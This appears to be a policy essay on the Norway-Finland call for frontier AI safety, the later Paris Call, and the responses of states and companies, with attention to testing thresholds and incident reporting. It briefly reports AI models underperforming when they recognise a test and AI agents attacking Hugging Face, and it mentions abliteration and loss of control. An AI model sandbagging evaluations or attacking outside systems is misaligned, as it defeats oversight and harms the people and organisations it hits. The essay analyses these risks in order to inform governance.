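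At present, AI companies usually decide for themselves whether they have crossed their own thresholds. California's law requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but does not set any. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary from early 2026, supports Anthropic's decision to release that model but describes the company's process for making such decisions as breaking down. Its author doubts that the process would reliably give the right answer for the next major version.

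The EU has gone further in giving the decision to a public authority. The AI Act's extra duties apply to models whose capabilities at least match those of the most advanced ones, and a model that reaches the 10^25 threshold is only presumed to belong in that group. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, using evidence such as test scores and the number of users.

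A definition that compares models with the best of their time never becomes outdated, but it can stop covering models that are still dangerous. A model that could help make a virus in 2026 will be just as dangerous in 2029, when it may be far behind the frontier. States that wanted to meet because of a particular danger would need to describe that danger rather than a model's rank.

A company can fail to notice that its model has crossed a threshold without cheating, for instance because its testers gave the model poor tools or too few attempts. Users may also find a new way to combine an existing model with other software, so that it crosses the threshold months after passing its tests. A company that wants to avoid a meeting can choose an easier test, train the model to do badly on a known one, or revise the threshold shortly before a model reaches it. The model may also perform below its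 ability if it recognises the test.

Governments could make this harder by using more than one measure. A company whose model reached a set compute or loss figure would have to let independent evaluators test it, and states would have to meet if the results were worrying enough. An expert committee with members from several countries could make that judgment, with access to the full results. The compute or loss figure would still need regular revision, but mistakes would matter less, because a false alarm would lead only to some tests and perhaps a meeting. For the same reason, states could set a lower threshold for meeting than for stopping a release.

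### What could a meeting decide?

The Call does not specify what states would do once they had met, who could convene the meeting, whether the company would have to attend or whether states would vote.

The least controversial outcome would be a warning. The company could explain what its model can do, and governments could tell hospitals, banks and power companies which weaknesses to fix first. If the evidence was unclear, states could commission a second set of tests. Baker and colleagues list further steps for a suspected violation, in rising order of severity: asking for clarification, starting a focused investigation, using more intrusive checks, and demanding a temporary pause at particular computing centres. The draft treaty of 2025 would go further by requiring owners to switch off chips whenever inspectors could not establish what the chips were doing.

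A meeting could also ask the developer to delay a release, limit access or protect the weights better against theft. If the developer refused, its home government would have to enforce the request. Other governments could keep the model off their markets, and would have more influence if they all did so on the same day. Governments would be wise to set a date or safety condition for lifting any restriction, since rival companies would otherwise have an interest in keeping it in place.

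States would have to meet quickly. If testers found a dangerous ability three weeks before a planned release, a summit two months later would be useless, so officials would need the authority to decide within days.

Claude Mythos Preview would have been a good first case, because Anthropic chose who could use the model. A meeting of states could have asked the company to include hospitals and power companies in Norway or Kenya, and Anthropic might well have agreed.

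## Can it work without the United States and China?

American companies build most frontier models, and their nearest rivals are Chinese. Neither country's government signed the Call, so the companies it mainly addresses are based outside the signatories' jurisdiction. Britain, Japan and India did not sign either.

### What the absent governments want

President Trump had rejected the AI executives' warnings before Støre and Stubb published anything. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's appeal for a slowdown came out, reporters asked Trump about it. He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He also said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). In a social media post, he called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" and wrote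 that the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a high IQ (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September, the day after the Call came out, that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He compared people who fear AI with people who had warned about global warming. But he also said "we have to be careful", according to *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026). *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that he promised to watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. That department mostly acts after someone has broken a law, so it is a poor substitute for testing a model before release.

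Trump accepts some government power over AI companies. In the "hoax" post he boasted of his administration's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over them and singled out Amodei. Around the beginning of June he had signed an executive order outlining a framework for overseeing advanced AI. He objects to the Call mainly because it would give foreigners a say, and softer wording would not have changed that.

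China's best-known comment came a week before the Call, on 14 September, when a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered a question about the American executives. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), he said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition serve no one's interest. The Chinese-language report, Cao and Wu's *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), is a little milder, with Guo criticising the spread of "threat narratives". Beijing may distrust the idea of a slowdown because one agreed now would leave American companies in the lead.

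China wants international rules. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reported that President Xi Jinping called in September for AI to stay "under human control", which is almost the same wording as the Call. China would find it easier than the United States to support a UN institution, but letting that institution's inspectors into a Chinese laboratory would be a much bigger step.

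Meanwhile, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a smaller arrangement of their own, consisting of a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's new name for the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. The announcement came five days after the Call, but Berkowitz reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had worked on the channel the weekend before, so the Call cannot have prompted it.

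The arrangement expanded in November. Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, where Bessent said they agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, a subject the Call leaves out (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on guardrails, which will mean little until officials specify them in writing. It also reported that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

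The two leading AI powers have begun to discuss testing, incident reports and human control, which are most of what the Call covers, but the signatories are not part of those talks. If an American model hacked into a hospital's computers in Nairobi, the new channel would not require anyone to tell Kenya.

Britain is the most surprising of the other absentees, since it held the first AI safety summit and has one of the best government testing institutes. It may have stayed out because Andy Burnham wants to broker his own agreement. The UK holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and the group includes the United States and China, along with Canada, Germany, France, Australia, Türkiye, South Africa and the EU, but not Norway or Finland. However, the G20 works by consensus, so Burnham would need Trump's consent to any text, which would probably have to be even milder than the Call.

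Japan and India have avoided strict AI laws. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes the technology and contains no penalties for companies, while the Indian government concluded in its November 2025 guidelines that the country did not need a separate AI law for the time being. Both countries also work closely with Washington on technology, but this cannot fully explain their absence, because Australia and Singapore do too and they signed. None of the five absent governments appears to have signed since.

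### The June order

The signatories' dependence on American AI became obvious three months before the Call. On 2 June Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos 5 model to European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, according to *Access is Not Safety* by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey.

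The order covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and applied to non-Americans inside the United States as well as abroad. Newsday's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that Anthropic had to suspend the models for all its customers to comply. Americans therefore lost access too, although the order was not meant to bar them. The government cited a national security concern that it did not specify. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that this concern proved overstated and that the government lifted the order on 1 July, after 19 days.

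Nobody reported a disaster in those 19 days, but an organisation that had just begun to search its systems with Mythos 5 would have had to stop without knowing when it could resume. Zach Meyers, of the Brussels think tank CERRE, told the Associated Press that the episode showed how Europe, Canada and others could end up "in an extremely vulnerable position". Carney said sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI" and that Canada needed to "build out and diversify".

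The order also complicates the case for the Call, because it showed that a government with authority over a company can halt the use of its frontier model within days. Many supporters of the Call want this kind of control. The countries that lost access took no part in the decision and could not examine the evidence for it. An international process would have allowed them to do both, but only if the United States had agreed to it.

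### Is the Call empty without them?

The simplest argument against the Call is that its signatories do not control the technology. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips. The other six G7 members together had 79,000, and three of them (Britain, Japan and Italy) did not sign the Call. These figures come from a count of known supercomputers that leaves out most of the world's chips, so the shares are rough, but the gap is too wide for the imprecision to matter much.

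Norway and Canada have tried to lead without the great powers before. In 1997 they were among the main sponsors of the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which more than 150 countries joined but the United States, China and Russia never did. The United States still used almost no such mines over the next two decades, perhaps partly because of the stigma. But unlike the treaty's members, who could give up their own mines, most of the Call's signatories have no frontier model to give up. The stigma has also proved fragile. Finland, Estonia and Latvia, all signatories of the Call, withdrew from the landmine treaty in 2025 and early 2026 because they feared Russia.

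The argument that the call can't work without the United States and China is weakest against the request for testing, which the leaders addressed to companies. The heads of the largest American companies have publicly asked for outside evaluation, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since given evaluators access without a federal order. Companies can also choose to give Norway's evaluators access, although Trump's threats might make them hesitate. California and New York have also passed frontier AI laws, so American opposition is not quite as uniform as the president's speech suggests.

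The absence of the United States and China is also a weak objection to the plan to spread expertise, since Kenya and Singapore can train evaluators together without Trump's support. Sharing incident reports is harder because most serious incidents will happen inside American companies, but the EU can already demand reports from those that sell in its market.

The argument is very strong when applied to verification. According to figures from Abecassis and colleagues, an international inspector who could not enter American or Chinese data centres would miss at least four-fifths of the world's AI computing power. The signatories could also do little about a model that a company used only internally. Many people who warn of loss of control believe that such models pose the greatest danger. If they are right, the Call cannot deal with the main problem until the United States and China take part.

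### What pressure could the signatories apply?

The EU's market is the easiest lever to use, because the AI Act already lets the European Commission fine developers and order models off the market. The EU has about 450 million people, and a company would lose a great deal of revenue by leaving, so the Commission could probably get thorough testing of any model an American company wanted to sell widely. It would have less success with Chinese open-weight models, since it could stop a European firm from selling one but could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

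Some of the harm would fall on Europeans. Companies sometimes withhold products from Europe because of its rules, as Meta did in 2024 with a new version of its Llama models. If the Commission banned a model like Mythos 5, European organisations would lose the same defensive tool they lost in June, this time because of a European decision. Trump might also retaliate. In August 2025 he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes and rules that he considered unfair to American companies. The chip threat is more serious for AI, because European data centres run mainly on American-designed chips.

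Chip-making equipment looks like the signatories' strongest source of leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light, and the German company Zeiss makes their mirrors. The Netherlands and Germany both signed the Call. If ASML stopped selling and servicing these machines, the world's supply of frontier AI chips would eventually shrink.

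In practice the Netherlands could hardly use ASML's machines as leverage against the United States. ASML makes an essential part, the light source, in San Diego, and American export law reaches many of the company's products. A ban on sales would first hurt chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea, along with everyone who buys phones and cars. It would also work slowly, because machines already in factories would keep running. The Dutch have largely used this leverage against China already, because they have never licensed exports of the most advanced machines there. They have also faced Chinese retaliation. When the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in the autumn of 2025, China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, and carmakers in several countries warned of stoppages within weeks.

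Some signatories have influence because they host data centres. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, and American companies are involved in a huge AI campus planned for Abu Dhabi. Host governments could make building permits and grid connections conditional on inspections or on power meters that detect training. This would be a cheap way to test verification, but it would be a weak threat, because a company that dislikes the terms can build in the United States or in a neighbouring country. For example, Sweden, which has not signed, also has plenty of the low-carbon electricity that attracts data centres to Norway.

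The signatories' capacity to evaluate models is small but would cost the least to build up. A respected institute that found a serious flaw could influence banks, insurers and hospitals in countries whose governments had no power over the developer. Companies also have reasons to want a good report from it, but it could not force them to hand over unreleased models. The strongest government institute outside the United States is British, and the signatories would gain more from persuading Burnham to share its results than from several of the levers above.

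Using any of these is harder because the costs would fall unevenly. The Netherlands would carry most of the cost of an equipment ban, and Ireland or the UAE most of the cost of strict rules for data centres, while every signatory would share the benefit. The Call offers no compensation, and it is hard to imagine the Dutch parliament putting ASML at risk without some.

### Could they build a frontier model together?

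Abecassis and colleagues think mid-sized economies should stop relying on pressure and build frontier models jointly. They say these "bridge powers" must now choose between dependency and weakness. A country that adopts American or Chinese models can lose access to them, and one that does without may fall behind in its economy and defences. The June order, which came seven months after they published this argument, supports their claim that countries can lose access.

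A partnership would pool computing power, researchers and data, the main things a developer needs. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so ten countries can share a bill that one could not afford alone. According to the memo's projections, that bill is growing fast.

| Projected cost of the leading project | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
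| The computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The EU has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing and plans to build five "gigafactories" of at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. The commitment is roughly the projected price of a single leading cluster in 2028. Abecassis and colleagues contrast the EU's commitment with Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure project, whose announced spending exceeds $100 billion a year. They concede that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment.

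Training one good model may be the easier part. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips as fast as the H100, running at 40% of their top speed, could do 10^26 operations in about 29 days. That is more than Anthropic needed for most of its 2026 models. But Anthropic's researchers also had years of experience and a lot of computing power for experiments, and a new partnership would start without the methods they had found.

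The memo is too optimistic about recruiting researchers. It says that 87 of the 100 most-cited people in AI come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and that a partnership could therefore "call home" many of them. That figure includes people who were born in Canada or France and have worked in California for 20 years. Some would return for a good salary and an inspiring project, but American companies can outbid almost any government.

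Computing power is scattered across Europe, and no single European site has enough electricity for the largest training runs. Hatz, who also helped write the memo, and Andersson Lipcsey suggest a partial solution, distributed training, in which data centres in different countries work on the same model. They acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated its newest techniques at the scale of the largest frontier models. They also acknowledge that a partnership does not produce chips. Its members would still buy most of theirs from American designers, so the US government could slow the project at any time.

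A cheaper option would be to use open-weight models, which no foreign government can switch off once a country has downloaded them. According to the memo, some come within about three months of the best closed models in certain abilities, but licences can restrict their use and governments may stop companies from releasing the most dangerous ones. Both objections are reasonable, but a hospital in Oslo that needs a dependable model could probably accept being some months behind, though a cyber defence agency would find that harder.

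It is also unclear whether another frontier developer would make anyone safer. A public partnership would have less commercial reason to rush, and its members could decide how to train and test its models. But Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey caution that it would not favour safety by default. Governments that had spent tens of billions would want results, and the American and Chinese companies might speed up in response. The better reason to build one is that it would protect its members from another cut-off. It could also serve the Call directly by testing its models the way the Call asks others to, which would at least show that a developer could do so and still compete.

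### The American-led alternatives

The executives' June proposal at the G7 summit would have solved the problem of the United States' absence by putting it in charge. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) cites a source who said that Amodei, at a closed-door lunch, suggested that allies cooperate on access to frontier models and on trade in chips, and leave China out. They would also work together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioterrorism. PYMNTS compared the idea to a NATO for AI. Altman asked for an international forum with "globally accepted standards for testing", which is close to what the 22 nations are asking for, though the executives reportedly proposed excluding China.

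Such a coalition might guarantee its members access to the best models, which the Call's leaders cannot do. But after the June order, other governments had good reason to doubt an American guarantee. A coalition without China would do nothing to control Chinese models and might make Beijing less willing to talk about them.

The United States has its own international initiative, Pax Silica, which is mostly about supply. The State Department set it up to secure the minerals, chips and other goods that AI depends on. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan as participants and reports criticism that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, that American strategy includes making American-led systems "the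 global default". Norway and Finland, the two countries behind the Call, had already joined Pax Silica by June, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

In November ten of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the UK (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). They agreed to coordinate more closely to protect sensitive technology, critical infrastructure and supply chains. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. China's Science and Technology Daily called the group an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of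 AI Cooperation* (2026).

Australia, Singapore and the UAE signed both documents, which are compatible because they address different risks. The Declaration is about keeping outsiders from stealing or misusing technology, while the Call is about whether the technology is safe in its makers' hands. A chip can reach its buyer through a secure supply chain and then be used to train a model that nobody has tested. Still, the three governments would find it awkward to press American companies too hard while depending on Washington for chips. Their officials may also spend more time on working groups that meet regularly than on the Call, a one-page statement with no follow-up date.

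### The bills in Congress

American legislators could do more to advance the Call's first request than all its signatories combined. In early December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* described three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which was law. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, which issued the June order, and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

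The proposals in Congress differ in how far they go. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, so far only a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when a model harms third parties through actions the developers did not intend. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. That limit would apply to work inside companies, which foreign market rules cannot reach. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Reason magazine has reported on a much more drastic bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who want to ban superintelligent AI.

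None of these looks likely to pass soon. Only one Republican has backed the SAFE AI Act, and Trump could veto any bill Congress passed. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of the bills will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next one. If a version eventually passed, American officials would have test results for nearly every leading Western model, and Norway, Kenya and the others would have to persuade them to share the results.

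## What have governments and companies done since?

Since September, more governments have signed the Call, and leaders have discussed AI safety at three large meetings, in the UN Security Council, in Paris and in Barbados. Global Issues reported on 20 November that 32 states and the European Commission had endorsed the Call. That is eight to ten more states than at the end of September, depending on whether Bahrain and Denmark were still endorsers then. The new signatures give the Call more weight but do not oblige anyone to act. Action on each of its three requests is a better measure of progress.

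### The Security Council meeting

On 23 September, two days after the Call came out, France convened a high-level meeting of the Security Council on AI and international security. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reported that Yoshua Bengio, who helps lead the UN's scientific panel on AI, was planned to speak first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July.

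The executives asked for much of what is in the Call. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are. He also wanted a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn one another of new threats.

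Altman went further than the Call on one point. The Call's leaders ask only for tests before deployment, while he said companies should not build a system unless they have strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. But if companies judge that evidence themselves, as they mostly do now, the rule would depend on their restraint.

Amodei first proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Nearly every state already belongs to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing them by any means, so the new ban would be easy to agree on but would add little unless governments also had to make companies prevent this use of AI. Second, he proposed evaluation systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify commitments. The Call's leaders have a similar role in mind for an international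 institution. Third, he proposed common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a way to notify other countries of incidents that matter for global security.

Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. The definition has to come first, since the existing American ones are so narrow. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio also called for frontier AI licensing. Licensing would be a much stronger rule than any in the Call.

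Delangue suggested making companies share full agent traces, the complete records of what an agent did. These would have been useful after the attack on his own company, since METR and Redwood Research could study only a limited period of the agents' activity. Other people could also learn from the records how to repeat an attack, so investigators would need to see them well before the public did. Delangue worried more than the other speakers that science-fiction imagery and describing AI as if it were human could frighten the public, and he thought such stories should not drive decisions. He thought the biggest risk was that a few companies and countries would have powerful AI and everyone else would not.

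Council members disagreed mainly about institutions. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the executives that governments could not leave the problem to them, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted an international framework to regulate the technology.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to The Malta Independent's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* adds that he urged governments to develop their own expertise and institutions and to cooperate by sharing best practices. Much of the Call is compatible with this. For example, Kenya could set up a testing institute and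 share methods with the American one. But he plainly rejected a global regulator, and probably any new UN institution with a say over American companies.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. He also warned against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology and encouraged countries to promote open-source models. Promoting them would make an emergency response harder, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

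Xinhua reported no decision by the Council, so the meeting put none of the Call's requests into practice. It did show that agreement would be easiest on better reporting of incidents. Bengio and all three executives wanted this, and neither the American nor the Chinese representative is reported to have objected. Two of the most important American developers also said on the record that they wanted common tests, which made it easier for Macron to ask them for signatures in November.

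### The Paris Call

Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, which about 50 leaders, executives and researchers attended in person or by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call, which both governments and companies signed. The companies' signatures are its main advance on the September text, in which national leaders asked companies to act but no company agreed to do so.

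The list of signatories changed quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Five were among the first signatories of the September Call, and press reports had added France by 24 September. The version the Dutch government published the next day adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Global Issues reported 17 states on 20 November, and three days later Macron claimed 18 heads of state and government.

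The British and Japanese signatures matter most, because neither country had signed the September Call. Bahrain's signature makes it less likely that the country quietly withdrew from the Call in September, when its name disappeared from some lists.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, along with Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. The Canadian list also includes Sakana AI, a Japanese company that is not on the Dutch list. Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), although both had made voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was on neither list, despite his warnings in September. The United States and China did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

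#### What the signatories declared

In the Paris Call, governments, researchers and developers jointly make three main commitments. They will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards and tools that keep pace with the models. The call singles out cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a company can tell which dangers it should test for, which it could not do from the September text.

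In the second commitment, on responsibility, the signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, throughout a model's life and with independent evaluation. How much this requires depends on the country. In the EU, the AI Act and its code of practice already give companies a lot to comply with. In a country with no standards for frontier models, the promise requires nothing until the government writes some. Governments also recognise that laws should make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

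The third commitment is to share information and set up early warning systems. It covers rapid alerts and a common way of classifying incidents. It also covers protection for whistleblowers and the study of a new reporting mechanism, neither of which governments had offered in September.

#### What the companies promised

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral accepted the same text as the other companies. They promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to assign clear internal responsibility for safety, with adequate resources and independent oversight.

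The companies will support evaluation by qualified outsiders only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". OpenAI and Anthropic already have evaluators in their offices and could keep this promise without changing anything. A company that gives outsiders very little access could also claim to be keeping it. The joint commitment to independent evaluation has none of these qualifications, so a government and a company could cite different passages to support conflicting interpretations.

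The companies make a firmer promise about shutting models down. They will build fail-safe mechanisms to stop model operations "within their control, including during training and internal use". This restores an idea of Støre's that the September Call left out, and explicitly covers the period before release, when the July attack began.

The companies do not say when they would use the promised mechanisms or who could order them to. They also cannot shut down copies of their models that other people have downloaded or stolen, because they no longer control them. This matters most for developers such as Mistral that publish the weights of some of their models. The companies acknowledge the risk of abliteration, a method of altering an open-weight model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but promise no particular remedy.

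#### How the wording changed

| Subject | The Call, September | The Paris Call, November |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | "Mandatory pre-deployment testing" | A common evaluation framework and compliance with national standards, but no explicit requirement to test before deployment |
| Independent evaluation | Qualified evaluators with "sufficient access" | A general commitment to it, which developers qualify with "where appropriate" |
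| Shutdown | Not mentioned | Developers will be able to stop models they control |
| Incidents | "Shared reporting of serious safety incidents" | Rapid alerts, a common classification and a study of whether a new mechanism would help |
| Institution | UN members explore creating one | Existing networks make evaluations easier to compare |
| Capability thresholds | States meet when a model crosses one | Not mentioned |

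The Paris Call in November dropped the words "mandatory" and "sufficient access", which had appeared in the September call. The September leaders could include them because no company had to agree. Altman and Amodei signed the Paris Call, so every promise in it had to be one they could keep, and probably one their lawyers had approved. It therefore demands less than the September call, but AI company leaders have agreed to it.

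The proposed institution fared worst. The Paris signatories point to the existing network of national AI institutes and do not mention a new body or what would prompt states to meet. Their published texts also differ on verification. The French and Dutch versions list it among the subjects on which results are urgent, but the Canadian version omits it from the same sentence. This may only mean that Canada posted an earlier draft.

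The meeting advanced the request for testing and evaluation a little, mainly through the shutdown promise and the companies' signatures. It made more progress on common standards and incident reports, where governments and developers now have a shared list of things to work out, but almost none on the requested institution.

#### Does it lack teeth?

Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said the declaration lacks teeth. According to the article's summary, the signatories also set no shared risk limits. This is a step back from the thresholds that companies promised at Seoul to set. The Paris Call also has no penalties, no deadlines and no one to check whether signatories keep their promises. A regulator might in principle treat a broken public promise as misleading, but phrases like "where appropriate" would make a breach hard to prove.

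None of the signatories appears to have answered CeSIA directly. The closest thing to a reply came two weeks later, when Macron argued in a video message to the summit in Barbados that agreeing to the Paris Call's principles should be a condition for access to markets, as allAfrica (2026) reported. That would give companies a reason to follow the declaration, since Google and Meta both earn a great deal in Europe. But France shares a single market with 26 other countries and could not close it to an AI company on its own. The EU would have to act, and it would first have to turn the principles into rules precise enough for a company to know whether it had met them.

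### Norway's plans and its statement with Britain

Three days after the Paris meeting, Norway and Britain signed a short agreement in Oslo. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists six areas in which the two governments will "explore collaboration". In one of them, the UK AI Security Institute and AI Norway, a Norwegian government centre for AI, will share best practices on security, testing and evaluation, and exchange knowledge of what advanced models can do and how dangerous they are. The two countries' cybersecurity agencies will also take part.

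This could be the most useful development for Norway since September, because the British institute has early access to American models. However, the ministers do not promise that British evaluators will share confidential results or let Norwegians join their tests, and Britain's agreements with the companies may not allow it. The statement creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law, and any cooperation depends on "available resources". It slightly advances the Call's request that countries gain access to expertise and trusted evaluation, though for now it helps only Norway, a rich country.

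In the statement, the two governments also say they want to make international AI rules more compatible and look for ways for British and Norwegian initiatives to support each other, so Britain may be willing to work with the Call without signing it. They also plan to cooperate on military AI, which the Call leaves out, including by jointly developing defence systems.

At home, Norway's government has mostly been preparing. *Norges KI-strategi er fra 2020. Nå skal den skrives på nytt* (Jørgenrud, 2026) reported on 5 October that the government would rewrite its 2020 national AI strategy. A week later, *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reported that the work also covered AI safety, and that ministers had met experts whose advice they would use both for this work and to follow up the Call. Urke reported that researchers had warned of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats.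 Professor Morten Goodwin, who had said in September that the Call had no real power, was positive about Norway taking the initiative on international control.

In early November the government also asked the public how ambitious Norway should be about AI (Rognsvåg, 2026, *Ber om dine innspill til norsk KI-politikk*). It then set up an expert group to look at the dangers more closely. The digitalisation ministry's announcement of 13 November, *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser* (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2026), describes a fast-working group that will assess what AI means for Norway's basic security interests. The group has eight members, led by the computer researcher Olav Lysne, and a deadline of 1 March 2027 (Teige, 2026, *Norway Weighs AI Threats*).

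All this is sensible, but it means that Norway, which launched the Call, will receive its experts' advice more than five months afterwards. A law would take even longer. Norway's plan to adopt the EU's AI Act, which predates the Call, remains its clearest route to compulsory testing.

Norway will also chair Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027. At a meeting in Copenhagen on 6 November, Micaelsen said AI would be Norway's main priority as chair, and his ministry said it would follow up the Call, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). The Nordic and Baltic countries are well suited to a first attempt at shared incident reporting because the group is a good size, its governments trust one another, and several of them signed the Call. Their ministers also agreed at the Copenhagen meeting that the region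 relies too much on a few providers of critical digital services.

### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November, the United Nations and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The organisers expected about 150 participants, including ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. Military AI was not on the agenda. No negotiated agreement was planned, so the summit could produce appeals and pledges but no new obligations.

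The main purpose of July's Global Dialogue was to involve countries that had played little part in earlier discussions. António Guterres said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Many of them are unprepared for AI incidents. Amandeep Singh Gill, his envoy for digital technologies, cited the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which found that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Countries without a team would gain little from a shared warning system because they would have nobody to receive the warnings.

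Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, Xinhua reported. She was almost certainly referring to the Norwegian and Finnish Call. Its central sentence is nearly the same, and Gill had named the Call three days earlier as part of the momentum behind the summit. The endorsement committed nobody to sign, but it shows that the Call has some appeal outside the mostly rich countries that started it.

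When asked, Mottley said a frontier AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. The Paris signatories had recognised the need for clear accountability across borders, but only for "large-scale damages". An attack on one Barbadian bank might be too small to qualify, even if it were a national emergency.

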